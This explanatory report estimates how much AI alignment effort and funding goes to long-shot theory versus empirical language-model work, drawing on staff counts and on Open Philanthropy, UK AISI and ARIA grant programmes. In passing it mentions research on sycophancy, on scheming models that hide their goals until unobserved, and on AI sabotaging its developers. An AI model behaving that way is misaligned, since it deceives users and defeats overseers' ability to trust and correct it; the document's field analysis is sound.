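# How much alignment research should be long-shot theory, and why proposals differ

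## What counts as long-shot theory, and what is a share of effort?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and alignment research is the technical work on that problem. It makes up much of the field of technical AI safety. Arb Research, in its third annual review of the field (December 2025), defines technical AI safety as technical work intended to keep future AI systems "from having large unintended negative effects on the world". This definition covers both retraining a chatbot so that it stops flattering its users and proving theorems about agents that nobody has built yet.

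Long-shot theory is mathematical or conceptual alignment research with a low or unknown chance of success, a long wait for results and a large payoff if it works. Empirical language-model work is alignment research that involves training, testing, monitoring or inspecting existing language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers and their funders disagree about how to divide people and money between the two. One branch of long-shot theory, agent foundations, is the study of what goals, decisions and beliefs are for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The research group Dovetail works in this branch and, according to its mission statement in *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* (2025), hopes to make powerful AI safer through foundational mathematics about the nature of AI agents.

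### One project of each kind

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, worked on ten known faults of language models. One was sycophancy, which they define as caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. For each fault they picked three to five benchmarks (standard tests with a numerical score) and set AI agents to invent training methods that would raise the scores. Each method trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program then measured how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

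(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

On each benchmark, a result of 0 means no change and 1 means a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across the benchmarks, so a method that left one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. On all ten faults, the best method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. Someone who works this way learns within hours whether an idea was good, but only for faults that already have benchmarks.

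The theory project comes from *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), which studies when one mind can be sure of translating its concepts into another's, for example a human's into an AI's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable, or "latent", and their latents may differ. Both latents must satisfy mediation, which means that once the latent's value is fixed, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses.

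Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has the guarantee exactly when her latent also satisfies redundancy, meaning that X₁ and X₂ each determine its value on their own. Their standard example is temperature. In a gas at equilibrium, you can determine the temperature from either of two distant chunks, and once you know it, the details of one chunk give no further information about the details of the other.

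Bob's latent must carry all the information X₁ and X₂ share, and a redundant latent consists of shared information, so Bob's latent determines it. Conversely, Bob could choose X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so a latent that is a function of every latent he could choose must be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone. The theorem also tolerates small errors. In a worked example with two batches of 1,000 coin flips, redundancy fails by about 0.058 bits of information and the guarantee holds to within about 0.12 bits.

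The proof involves no AI model, and the paper's only computation is a short script for the coin flips. If the programme succeeded, a developer might be able to guarantee that people can read an AI's concepts correctly, which would be very valuable. Wentworth and Lorell call their conditions "a first step" and note that a natural latent does not always exist. The theorem also does not establish whether the concepts that matter for safety have this form inside a real language model.

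### Distance, delay and odds

The two projects differ in how far removed they are from experiment, how long they take to produce results, and how likely they are to succeed. These features usually go together, but a project can have one without the others.

Some theorists consider working without experiments part of the subject. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) says he spends his working life reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems, and has never felt the need to run an experiment. Powerful agents do not exist yet, and he thinks building one to study it would be far too dangerous. He also thinks current models do not show the phenomenon he is interested in. He compares his approach to that of Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936 without laboratory experiments.

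A long reply under Altair's essay rejects this. The commenter argues that humans and today's language models are both agents to some degree, and that anyone can query the models cheaply. If a theory of agency gives no insight into either, the commenter sees no reason to trust it about the first dangerous AI, which may well resemble both. The commenter seems right that some of the distance between theory and experiment comes from the theorists' choice of method, and at least one theory has since moved closer to experiment. In August 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor introduced infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decision-making that replaces the single probability distribution of ordinary Bayesian reasoning with a set of distributions. Almost six years later, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compared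 learning agents of this kind with conventional ones.

Calling theory a long shot means that it is unlikely to succeed, not that some other approach has better odds. Someone who gives theory a 5% chance of solving the problem and everything else 1% considers theory both a long shot and the best bet. Several proponents think theory is the only route likely to work at all. Altair concedes that agent foundations is harder than most research but still believes that a good future requires it.

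A review posted under Richard Ngo (2024), *Defining alignment research*, gives one reason for such a view. The reviewer separates "fragile" methods, which work if people can tolerate failures and repair the system after each one, from "robust" methods, which people need when they cannot tolerate even one failure. Someone who expects no chance to recover from a very capable AI's first serious failure will see little hope in trial and error, however quickly it produces results today.

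### The borderline cases

Much alignment research falls somewhere between the benchmark project and the theorem. Containing a proof does not make a project long-shot theory, because a proof is one of the easiest things in research to check. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts alignment work by how people can evaluate it. He considers work easiest to evaluate when people need only check whether a numerical score improved, as with the benchmarks of Chen and colleagues. He counts mathematics as "normal science", alongside experiments, and reserves the term "conceptual research" for work that people can judge only by thinking about it. The proof in *Natural Latents* is normal science on his scheme, harder to evaluate than a benchmark score but still open to well-established methods of checking. The claim that the proof's definitions pick out the right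 features of a real AI is still conceptual, and most of the doubt about long-shot theory concerns claims of this kind. Altair similarly writes that agent-foundations researchers are still working out which mathematical objects they should study.

Some theory about neural networks, the trained systems inside all current language models, counts as long-shot theory, and some counts as empirical work. Developmental interpretability uses mathematics to detect structural shifts inside a network while it trains. Arb Research files it under interpretability, and it belongs with empirical work because its researchers examine networks that exist. "Heuristic explanations", which Arb Research files under theory, is more ambitious. Its researchers want a formal method that predicts a network's behaviour at least as accurately as running it on many sample inputs, so that they can foresee rare and extreme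 outputs. Anyone can compare such a prediction with sampling on a small network, which keeps the work close to experiment. But a method that certifies the worst behaviour of a large model is much further off, so the programme only just counts as long-shot theory.

Debate is a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, in the hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Testing it with present models is empirical work. Other researchers use complexity theory, the mathematics of how much computation a problem requires, to try to prove that debate would give correct answers if the debaters had enough training and the judge had good enough data. Such proofs fit under "asymptotic guarantees" in the theory section of Arb Research's list. Their method is theoretical, but they concern a procedure that a developer could run now, and they are meant to strengthen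 the safety case for it (the structured argument that a system is safe to use). They are less of a long shot than agent foundations, and it is reasonable to count them as theory but not as long-shot theory.

Whether formal verification counts as long-shot theory depends on how ambitious it is. Formally verifying a system means proving that it meets a precise written specification, which engineers already do for some ordinary software. Researchers working on Guaranteed-Safe AI hope to extend the method to the outputs of powerful AI systems, using a mathematical model of the world to define what counts as harm. Ngo thinks that specifying or verifying any non-trivial safety property of a model would take significant research breakthroughs. Arb Research lists Guaranteed-Safe AI under "safety by construction" rather than in its theory section, but this ambitious version is a long shot because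 it has low odds of success and would take a long time to produce results.

Research on the safety of brain-like AI is further from experiment than any of these. Its researchers try to identify the brain circuits behind human social and moral instincts, so that developers could give a future AI something similar. They can draw on neuroscience, but the AI they have in mind would use what Arb Research's entry calls "a yet-to-be-invented variation" on an existing type of reinforcement learning (training by reward), so nobody can test the proposal on the system it is meant for. Little of the work needs to be mathematical, so a count of mathematicians alone would miss it.

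A project can also move from one category to the other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies agents that must predict their own actions along with everything else in their world, a central topic of agent foundations. It proves theorems about how groups of these idealised agents settle into stable behaviour, then uses them as a model of today's AI agents, which also predict actions and observations together. The work is still theory, but a researcher could now look for the predicted behaviour in existing systems.

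Other ways of sorting the field don't use this distinction. Ngo arranges research by whether it studies behaviour or inner cognition, and by how much it concentrates on the worst case. This puts agent foundations next to mechanistic interpretability, which is empirical work that reverse-engineers a network's internal computations. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry in its review, and it lists some people and papers under several headings. Adding up the headings to estimate theory's share of the field would therefore count some people twice.

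### What a share of effort measures

A stated share is a proportion that a person or organization names or describes, as when a researcher writes that a fifth of the field should do theory. An implied share is one that someone else calculates from grants, head-counts or ratings, and it may be unintended. For example, a foundation that funds whichever applications look strongest may give 4% of its money to theory without considering what the figure should be.

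Either kind of share can refer to people, money or computing power. Counts of people often use full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person's full-time work or the same amount spread over several people. *My overview of the AI alignment landscape*, an older survey, describes it as unclear which resource matters most, since training large models takes a lot of capital but the time of researchers, especially senior ones, seemed to be the scarcest input.

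The choice of measure affects the answer because theorists are cheap to fund, using almost no computing power, while an empirical researcher may need a good deal of it. AI agents that do research complicate the count further, because a head-count leaves out their work. Chen and colleagues ran five agents in parallel for up to 48 hours on each of their ten faults. That is as many as 2,400 hours of work, more than a person does in a full-time year. They report that running an agent costs roughly $4 an hour, so the total is less than $10,000, excluding the cost of training the models.

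Theory's share also depends on who is counted in the total. Arb Research guesses that more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense" work on the routine adjustment of models' behaviour at AI companies. If 3 of a field's 100 researchers are theorists, theory's share is 3%, but including 500 company staff in the total would reduce it to 0.5%.

The most common source of confusion is probably the difference between average and marginal shares. Theory's average share is its part of all the effort in the field, and its marginal share is its part of the next researchers hired or the next money spent. Suppose someone wants the next ten hires in the invented field of 100, which has 3 theorists, to all be theorists. That person is proposing a marginal share of 100%, which would leave the field with 13 theorists among 110 researchers, an average share of about 12%. A second person who objects that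 theory deserves only about 12% of the field seems to disagree, but wants the same ten hires.

The opposite mistake, thinking people agree when they don't, is harder to notice. Suppose two people both say "10% for theory", but one means 10% of the next ten hires and the other means 10% of the whole field. If the field now has 100 researchers, three of them theorists, the first person wants one of the next ten hires to be a theorist, while the second wants eight, to bring the total to 11 out of 110.

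Measuring effort by spending instead of headcount changes the share again. Suppose each theorist costs $150,000 a year and each empirical researcher costs $400,000, including computing (both figures are invented). The 13 theorists, who make up 12% of the people, would then account for about 5% of the spending.

A marginal share also describes the next person in general, so it need not match what any particular researcher does. *My research agenda in agent foundations* says that a marginal person would do more good by working to slow down AI development than by joining agent foundations. Its author works on theory anyway, because theorising is their comparative advantage.

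## How many researchers work on theory now?

Probably a few dozen people work on long-shot theory, or roughly 2% to 6% of technical AI safety researchers. The best evidence is a count by organization and an annual review by research topic. The percentages below are calculated from their staff numbers.

### Counting by organization

In September 2025 Stephen McAleese published a list of organizations that do technical AI safety research, with an estimate of the full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each. It updated a count from 2022, when he put the technical field at about 300 FTEs. He looked for organizations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and compiles reports, and then visited their websites to estimate the staff himself. His list has 70 entries and 645 FTEs. After removing organizations that have closed, he arrived at 620 active FTEs. (The rows of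 his table actually add up to 649, or 624 without the closed organizations, but the difference is too small to matter here.)

McAleese gives each organization one category and puts three active groups under agent foundations: Dovetail (5 FTEs), Orthogonal (1) and CORAL (2), where Vanessa Kosoy develops infra-Bayesianism. Together they have 8 FTEs, or 1.3% of the 620, compared with 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute.

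Agent foundations is only one branch of long-shot theory, so 1.3% is too low. The Alignment Research Center (4 FTEs) works on heuristic explanations. ARIA, a British government research funder, has one person on the list under "provably safe AI", and Steven Byrnes works alone on the safety of brain-like AI. Adding these three gives 14 FTEs, or 2.3%, which is the best estimate of the share of long-shot theorists available from the list.

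A more generous count would include four groups that draw heavily on theory:

- Timaeus (8 FTEs) works on developmental interpretability.
- Simplex (2) studies language models with computational mechanics, a mathematical account of what a system must keep track of in order to predict the future.
- PIBBSS (5) brings in researchers from other disciplines.
- ACS (5) builds formal models of how agents combine into larger agents, and has also run experiments on how language models interact.

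That makes 34 FTEs, or 5.5%. But Timaeus and Simplex do mostly empirical work, so 5.5% is probably too high for the organizations on this list. A count of all theory, long shot or not, could also include Vincent Conitzer's group (8 FTEs), which works on game theory for AI agents. The total would then be 42 FTEs, or 6.8%.

Agent foundations also depended heavily on one employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for many years the main centre of the subject. The four agent-foundations groups on the list had 18 FTEs between them, 10 of them at MIRI, so the category lost more than half of its FTEs when MIRI gave up theory for policy work in 2024. McAleese's separate list of non-technical organizations includes MIRI with 5 FTEs in advocacy.

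### Who the count leaves out

Some of the theorists who disappeared from McAleese's list are still working on theory. Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, who both used to work at MIRI, are still doing agent foundations according to Arb Research, but they have no entry. Neither do Wentworth and Lorell, who proved the theorem about natural latents. McAleese includes other people who work alone, such as Byrnes, so these omissions look like oversights. The list also hides theorists by giving each organization a single category. The AI Security Institute is listed under evaluations, but it also has people working on asymptotic guarantees, a programme that Arb Research estimates at 5 to 10 FTEs.

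The list leaves out many empirical researchers too. A commenter who works on technical safety at a university objected that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organizations, while plenty of academics do the same work without the label. The commenter suggested looking at Chinese research institutes and American "responsible AI" centres. McAleese agreed that he was using staff at safety organizations as a stand-in for the field. He said his total would miss, for example, a language-model researcher who spends half the week on ordinary benchmarks and half on new alignment methods.

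His figures for the large AI companies are rough and probably low. He gives OpenAI 15 FTEs, while Arb Research lists 17 people there under "some names", though they may not all work on safety full-time. He gives Anthropic 40, all under interpretability, but Arb Research lists thirteen safety teams there, covering subjects that include interpretability, trust and safety, and model welfare.

At least one error goes in the other direction. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. Removing one entry lowers the total to 610 or 580, but theory's 14 FTEs are still only 2.3% or 2.4% of it.

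Because so few researchers work on theory, overlooking a few theorists changes its share much more than overlooking the same number of empirical researchers. If McAleese missed ten full-time theorists and no one else, the true share is 3.8% instead of 2.3%. For the share to still be 2.3%, he must also have missed more than 400 other researchers. That is possible, given how many academics work on language models, so it's unclear whether the omissions make 2.3% too low or too high.

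### Counting company staff

The choice of total can matter more than any of these corrections. The 500 or more company staff in Arb Research's estimate work on post-training, the adjustment of a model after its initial training. Adding 500 people to McAleese's 620 gives a total of 1,120, although a few of them may already be among the company staff he counted. Theory's share then falls by almost half:

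| Who counts as a theorist | FTEs | Share of 620 | Share of 1,120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-foundations groups only | 8 | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| The above, plus the Alignment Research Center, ARIA and Byrnes | 14 | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| The above, plus Timaeus, Simplex, PIBBSS and ACS | 34 | 5.5% | 3.0% |

The figure of 500 is very uncertain. A year earlier, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) estimated more than 1,000 for the same kind of work, which it labelled a "non-agenda". Half of these people are unlikely to have left in a year, so the reviewers probably changed their minds about whom to count. If the total included 1,000 company staff, the 14 theorists would be 0.9% of it.

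The smaller total, which leaves out post-training staff, is more useful to a funder deciding what to support. AI companies would employ these staff anyway because their products depend on the work, and no grant-maker could move them into theory. But someone who expects ordinary post-training to solve most of the alignment problem has good reason to include them.

The total could also include governance. McAleese counts 489 FTEs in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Long-shot theory's 14 FTEs are 1.3% of the combined technical and non-technical total.

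### Counting by topic

Arb Research estimates staff by research agenda instead of by employer, so it picks up people who work alone or inside larger organizations. Eight agendas in its theory section have staff estimates. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which includes infra-Bayesianism, has 3 FTEs, and asymptotic guarantees has 5 to 10. Each of the other six has 1 to 10:

- heuristic explanations
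- natural abstractions, the programme that *Natural Latents* belongs to
- tiling agents, the study of how an AI could modify itself and keep its goals
- high-actuation spaces, an attempt to describe an AI's goals in a way that does not depend on the hardware or type of computation it uses
- two agendas on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down

These estimates add up to between 14 and 73 FTEs. The range is too wide to be much help, and the total includes some people twice. Wentworth and Lorell, for example, appear under both natural abstractions and corrigibility.

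The names are more informative. The theory section lists 41 different people, including eight in an agent-foundations entry that has no staff estimate. Excluding the eight who work on asymptotic guarantees, which is theory but not long-shot theory, leaves 33. The comparable groups on McAleese's list (CORAL, Dovetail, Orthogonal and the Alignment Research Center) have a total of 12 full-time equivalents (FTEs). Some of the 33 surely do theory only part of the time, and Arb Research doesn't claim to name everyone. A reasonable guess is that 20 to 30 FTEs work on these agendas, about twice what McAleese's list implies.

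The two sources disagree most about how many people work on Guaranteed-Safe AI. McAleese lists only one person under provable safety, at ARIA, while Arb Research estimates 10 to 100 FTEs across universities, non-profits and other bodies. Some of this work is near-term engineering rather than long-shot theory. For instance, one listed output is a benchmark for AI systems that write formally verified programs. But if 30 of these people work on the ambitious version, they equal or outnumber all the theorists in the previous paragraph.

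The staff estimates for the whole review give another way to calculate the share. If we leave out post-training and count "100+" as 100 and the eight agent-foundations names as 8 FTEs, the low ends of the ranges add up to about 1,150 and the high ends to about 2,880. Double counting inflates both totals, but it affects theorists and empirical researchers alike, so the ratio between them may still be roughly right.

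Long-shot theory here means the theory section, excluding asymptotic guarantees, plus brain-like AI and Guaranteed-Safe AI. The low estimate is 28 FTEs, or 2.4% of the corresponding total, and the high estimate is 176 FTEs, or 6.1%. Without Guaranteed-Safe AI, the shares are 1.6% and 2.6%. So the review supports a figure close to McAleese's 2.3% unless much of the work on Guaranteed-Safe AI counts as long-shot theory.

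### How far to trust the review

The staff estimates in the review are guesses. Its *Methodology* page describes how the reviewers collected and sorted more than 3,000 links, but not how they estimated staff. They used only public information, and they admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that someone can already write a paper about. Early-stage theory often can't be written up yet, so they have probably missed more of it than of empirical work.

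The review also contained fabricated references. A commenter from AE Studio, a company with its own entry, pointed out that three of its listed papers had invented titles attached to genuine links. A listed critique of the company's work did not exist, and its web address was a placeholder. The commenter suspected that a language model had made them up. Arb Research has since corrected the titles, and it maintains that people wrote the review, using language models only for simple, closely supervised tasks. The mistakes were in an entry on empirical work and did not involve staff numbers. But they went uncorrected even though ten friends of the team checked the review and 50 specialists were asked for comments, so a wrong staff estimate could easily have been missed too.

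### Changes since 2023

There are two earlier editions of the review, and a few agendas can be followed through all three. The table shows their estimated FTEs:

| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Brain-like AI safety | 1 | 1 | 1–5 |
| QACI | 3 | 1–10 | no entry |
| Guaranteed-Safe AI | 6 | 10–50 | 10–100 |
| Developmental interpretability | 10 | 10+ | 10–50 |
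| Post-training | about 1,000 | 1,000+ | 500+ |

QACI (question-answer counterfactual intervals) is Orthogonal's proposal for an AI that works out its own objective from a fully mathematical definition. The 2023 figure for Guaranteed-Safe AI combines two early programmes, Open Agency Architecture (5) and provably safe systems (1), and the reviewers put question marks beside both numbers.

Guaranteed-Safe AI is the only long-shot programme in the table that has clearly grown. The learning-theoretic agenda gained one person while the technical field, by McAleese's figures, was growing from 300 FTEs towards 620. A project with only one or two people can end when one of them changes jobs, and several projects that were this small in 2023 no longer have their own entries, including a mathematical definition of disempowerment and a formal account of the boundaries between agents.

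A trend for theory as a whole is harder to establish, partly because the 2023 edition classified more work as theory, including an 11-person effort at the company Conjecture to build AI that partly imitates human reasoning. The reviewers also spent twice as long on each entry in 2025 as in 2024 and collected about 800 links, up from 300. They attribute the increase partly to growth in the field and partly to having "looked harder", and the wider ranges in the last column probably have the same causes.

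No newer head-count of this kind seems to have appeared in 2026. McAleese's data fit growth of 21% a year, and Arb Research puts the rate at around 20%. At 21%, his 620 FTEs would have grown to about 750 by September 2026. This is only a projection, and the model he fitted in 2022 predicted 484 FTEs for 2025, well short of the 620. Long-shot theory would have needed only about three more full-time people to keep its 2.3% share as the field grew to 750.

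## How much do funders give to theory?

Grants help decide how many theorists the field will have in a few years, so funders could be raising or lowering theory's present share of about 2%. Two recent programmes, one British and one from the American funder Open Philanthropy, have each had between $35 million and $40 million for technical alignment research, but neither set aside a fixed amount for theory. Open Philanthropy steered applicants away from most long-shot theory, while the British programme sought mathematicians and economists.

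### What Open Philanthropy invited in 2025

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), it expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and more if enough of the applications were good. This was a large increase. Transformer, in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded around $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the whole of 2024. (Transformer is a news outlet whose own main funder is Open Philanthropy.)

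The call covered 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy put a star beside its eight favourites and a dagger beside three for which it would set a high bar, and it advised anyone with a choice to avoid the daggers. Five of the 21 areas are either theoretical or ambitious bets:

| Research area | Mark | What applicants could propose |
|---|---|---|
| White-box estimation of rare misbehaviour | Star | Ways to work out, from a model's internal activity, the probability of an output too rare to find by sampling |
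| Theoretical study of inductive biases | None | Theories of what kinds of solution training tends to find |
| Conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI | Dagger | Arguments about future risks and how to avoid them, and foundational research on agency |
| New moonshots for aligning superintelligence | Dagger | Entirely new approaches to aligning AI far more capable than people |
| More transparent architectures | Dagger | New designs for language models that people could understand more easily |

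The area "More transparent architectures" is a gamble but not theory, because applicants eventually had to build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a small existing model. The other 16 areas are empirical. In one, for example, researchers test whether human or AI overseers would catch an AI trying to sabotage its developers.

Only the areas on conceptual clarity and moonshots, which make up 10% of the list, clearly include long-shot theory. Adding the study of inductive biases brings theory to 14%, and adding rare misbehaviour brings it to 19%. These are shares of the areas listed, not of the money. The funder was not planning an even split, which would have given each area about $1.9 million, because it asked people to choose some areas and avoid others.

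Agent foundations had an even smaller role than the list of areas suggests. Most of the projects Open Philanthropy proposed under conceptual clarity were essays that would assess existing research agendas, describe how a catastrophe might happen, or forecast AI progress. It said it "may also be interested" in foundational research on agency, if that would help people understand the risks.

### The theory it preferred

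The two theoretical areas without daggers are both closely connected to experiment. If a model would do something disastrous on one input in a billion, someone who tries a million inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. Researchers who study rare misbehaviour try to estimate its probability from the model's internal activity instead. In a companion guide to the 21 areas, Open Philanthropy (2025) prefers to start with cases where brute-force sampling is still feasible, so that researchers can compare their estimates with the true rate. It calls this research one of its favourite topics for people with strong theoretical backgrounds. The work is close to the Alignment Research Center's programme on heuristic explanations.

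Inductive biases are the tendencies that lead training to one solution when several would fit the data equally well. Two networks could behave identically throughout training, one because it is honest and the other because it is scheming, meaning it hides its real goals until people stop watching. Training scores wouldn't distinguish them, so a developer would want to know which one training is more likely to produce. Open Philanthropy thinks a theory of training could dramatically advance this question if someone managed to connect it with a theory of the conditions for scheming.

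Open Philanthropy attached strict terms, however. Applicants could not rely heavily on assumptions that fail in realistic settings, and they had to verify that real networks do not commonly violate their theoretical claims. Open Philanthropy also wanted regular experiments, first on toy models and then, as early as possible, on real language models.

These terms reflect Open Philanthropy's general view that experiments are more sensible than mathematics or theorising wherever they can answer a question about today's models. It makes an exception for questions that would require an exhaustive search, such as whether any possible input would trigger a dangerous output, and it expects theory to become more necessary for such questions as AI advances. A project like Wentworth and Lorell's on natural latents would probably have had to apply as foundational research on agency, a category marked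 with a dagger.

### Why it set a high bar

Open Philanthropy marks conceptual research with a dagger because the topic has "historically exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and because Open Philanthropy might not have the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. It is equally worried about its expertise on moonshots, and adds that past attempts have failed to make clear progress, especially towards methods that could compete with language models using a similar amount of computing power.

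If the main reason is that theory seldom makes progress, every funder should be wary of it. But if the main reason is that Open Philanthropy has trouble judging theory, a funder with specialist reviewers might do better, and a low share of theory in Open Philanthropy's grants would be weak evidence about theory's value. Open Philanthropy cautions that the list favours areas its evaluators know well and does not rank areas by objective importance.

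Open Philanthropy thinks many techniques that might make early powerful AI safe will probably break down when AI can outsmart people completely. Keeping AI safe beyond that point seems to require fundamental research towards "a more principled theory" of how AI systems behave. It accepts that such research often takes decades to become useful, but thinks there may still be time if AI advances slowly, if society slows it down or if AI assistants can do much of the research.

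The terms for long shots favoured people who had already succeeded at something similar. Applicants studying agency needed a strong record in "philosophically challenging domains", and Open Philanthropy preferred proposals with some link to experiments. Those proposing a moonshot needed a record of progress in a difficult field with little feedback, and a strong case that their central problems were tractable. They also had to explain how success would prevent scheming or make it harmless.

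Someone without a finished plan could instead ask for a planning grant, which would pay for three or six months of writing, getting advice and finding colleagues, and occasionally for a small pilot. This is a cheap way to explore a long shot, but a few months is very little time for research that may need years.

### Open Philanthropy's earlier grants

The call shows Open Philanthropy's preferences, but it contains no budget for any area and no list of awards. Its earlier grants are better evidence of its spending. In April 2022 it recommended $16.6 million for the alignment projects listed in *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) by Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Open Philanthropy's money. The recipients included several university researchers in interpretability. All the projects had to work with deep learning, the technique behind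 today's language models. This excluded theorems about agents in the abstract, so long-shot theory's share was probably close to zero regardless of who applied.

Open Philanthropy had also been a major funder of agent foundations through its grants to MIRI. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million over three years in 2017, about $2.7 million in 2019 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020. The total is about $14.6 million.

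Before making the earliest of these grants, in 2016, Open Philanthropy asked its technical advisers and outside academics to review MIRI's papers, and the reviews left it with strong reservations about the research. It still gave the money, partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem early and had brought people into the field, so the grant is poor evidence that Open Philanthropy believed in the theory.

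Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI is better evidence. An outside machine-learning researcher had written a very favourable review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Most of the advisers' arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now saw a stronger case that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, especially since it was unlike other safety research. This reasoning supports funding a long shot, because the money could be well spent even if the research would probably fail.

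According to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, its programme on AI risk had made more than 320 grants worth over $450 million by May 2025. The MIRI grants are about 3% of that. The total includes governance and training, so MIRI's share of the technical grants alone would be higher, and other theorists have received money too. But MIRI did not spend everything on theory. All four grants date from 2020 or earlier, while most of the $450 million was granted later, so 3% is probably too high as a guide to Open Philanthropy's grants since then.

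### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched its Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. UK AISI wrote that it had deliberately focused on research areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. It was therefore choosing where to add funding, not proposing how the whole field should divide its funding.

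In *Our priority research areas*, UK AISI set out questions for different academic disciplines, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The subjects include computational complexity, economic theory and game theory, cognitive science, and information theory and cryptography. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short forum post from soon after the launch, calls the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad". UK AISI warns that some areas have longer descriptions mainly because its staff and collaborators had worked on them more, so the share of the agenda devoted to theory doesn't show how much of the money theory would receive.

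UK AISI quotes two of the project's seven expert advisers, Andrea Lincoln of Boston University and Shafi Goldwasser of Berkeley, in support of approaches that seek provable guarantees of alignment. Lincoln argues that proofs suit a problem whose solution has to withstand "optimization pressure", such as a capable system searching hard for any weakness. Goldwasser has a similar worry about deliberate attacks. The other five advisers do not mention proofs. One of them, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood Research, which is best known for experiments on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy.

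By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, UK AISI reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one application in 13. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average award was £450,000. The projects are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

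### Sorting the awards

UK AISI does not divide the awards into theory and experiment in its announcement. A simple rule is to count a project as theory if its main promised result is a theorem, a formal model or a conceptual argument, and as empirical if the main result is a system that researchers have built, trained or tested. Theory is a long shot if it would take many years to find out whether it applies to real AI. Five of the projects show how the rule works:

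- LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing an AI system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. This is an ambitious project but an empirical one.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. They will model how an AI's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences, and what changes when its designers can make it forget. This is theory, but it concerns systems that people already use, so it is not clearly a long shot.
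- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network during training. Its behaviour should follow a known probability distribution, which could make the outcome of training easier to predict. The idea is mathematical, but they will test it at a meaningful scale, so the project is empirical.
- Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford will formulate a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned and catastrophically dangerous AI. This is theory and probably a long shot.
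- John Duchi leads another Stanford project, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, on what data AI agents need if they are to reflect people's honest preferences. It could lead to theorems, experiments or both, so the rule does not settle it.

The descriptions of Van Roy's and Duchi's projects come from Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, and the other three from UK AISI's announcement.

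Two of the five are clearly theory, so theory makes up at least 3.3% of the 60 awards by number. Van Roy's project is long-shot theory, so that category makes up at least 1.7%. We can't infer from these five that 40% of all the awards are theory, because UK AISI chose three of them to show the range of the portfolio and the other two happen to involve the same Stanford department. Other awards went to machine-learning groups at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, which announced them in *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety*. One of these groups develops safe and steerable AI agents, which suggests empirical work.

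Theory's true share is probably several times the 3.3% minimum. UK AISI names mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science in describing the 60 projects, and a lot of work in the first three consists of theorems and formal models. The share of long-shot theory is harder to guess. The institute assessed every application for feasibility and "actionability", among other things, and helped shortlisted applicants improve their execution plans. A proposal to prove something about a training procedure that developers could soon use would do better on these criteria than one from a researcher who still doesn't know which mathematical object to study.

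The share by money is even less certain. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports awards ranging from £50,000 to £1 million, so two awards could make up anywhere from 0.4% to 7.4% of £27 million. UK AISI can also give projects cloud computing and credits for using AI models. Theorists need these less, so a share based on cash alone will overstate theory's part of the total support.

It is also unclear how long this support will last. When UK AISI announced the awards, it expected to open a second round in summer 2026. By August it was saying that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

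### ARIA and the smaller funds

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme may be the largest British investment in this kind of mathematics. It began in 2024 with a budget of £59 million, more than twice that of the Alignment Project. The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks another AI's proposed actions against a mathematical model of the world and proves that the risk of harm stays below an agreed limit. This is the ambitious version of Guaranteed-Safe AI and counts as a long shot.

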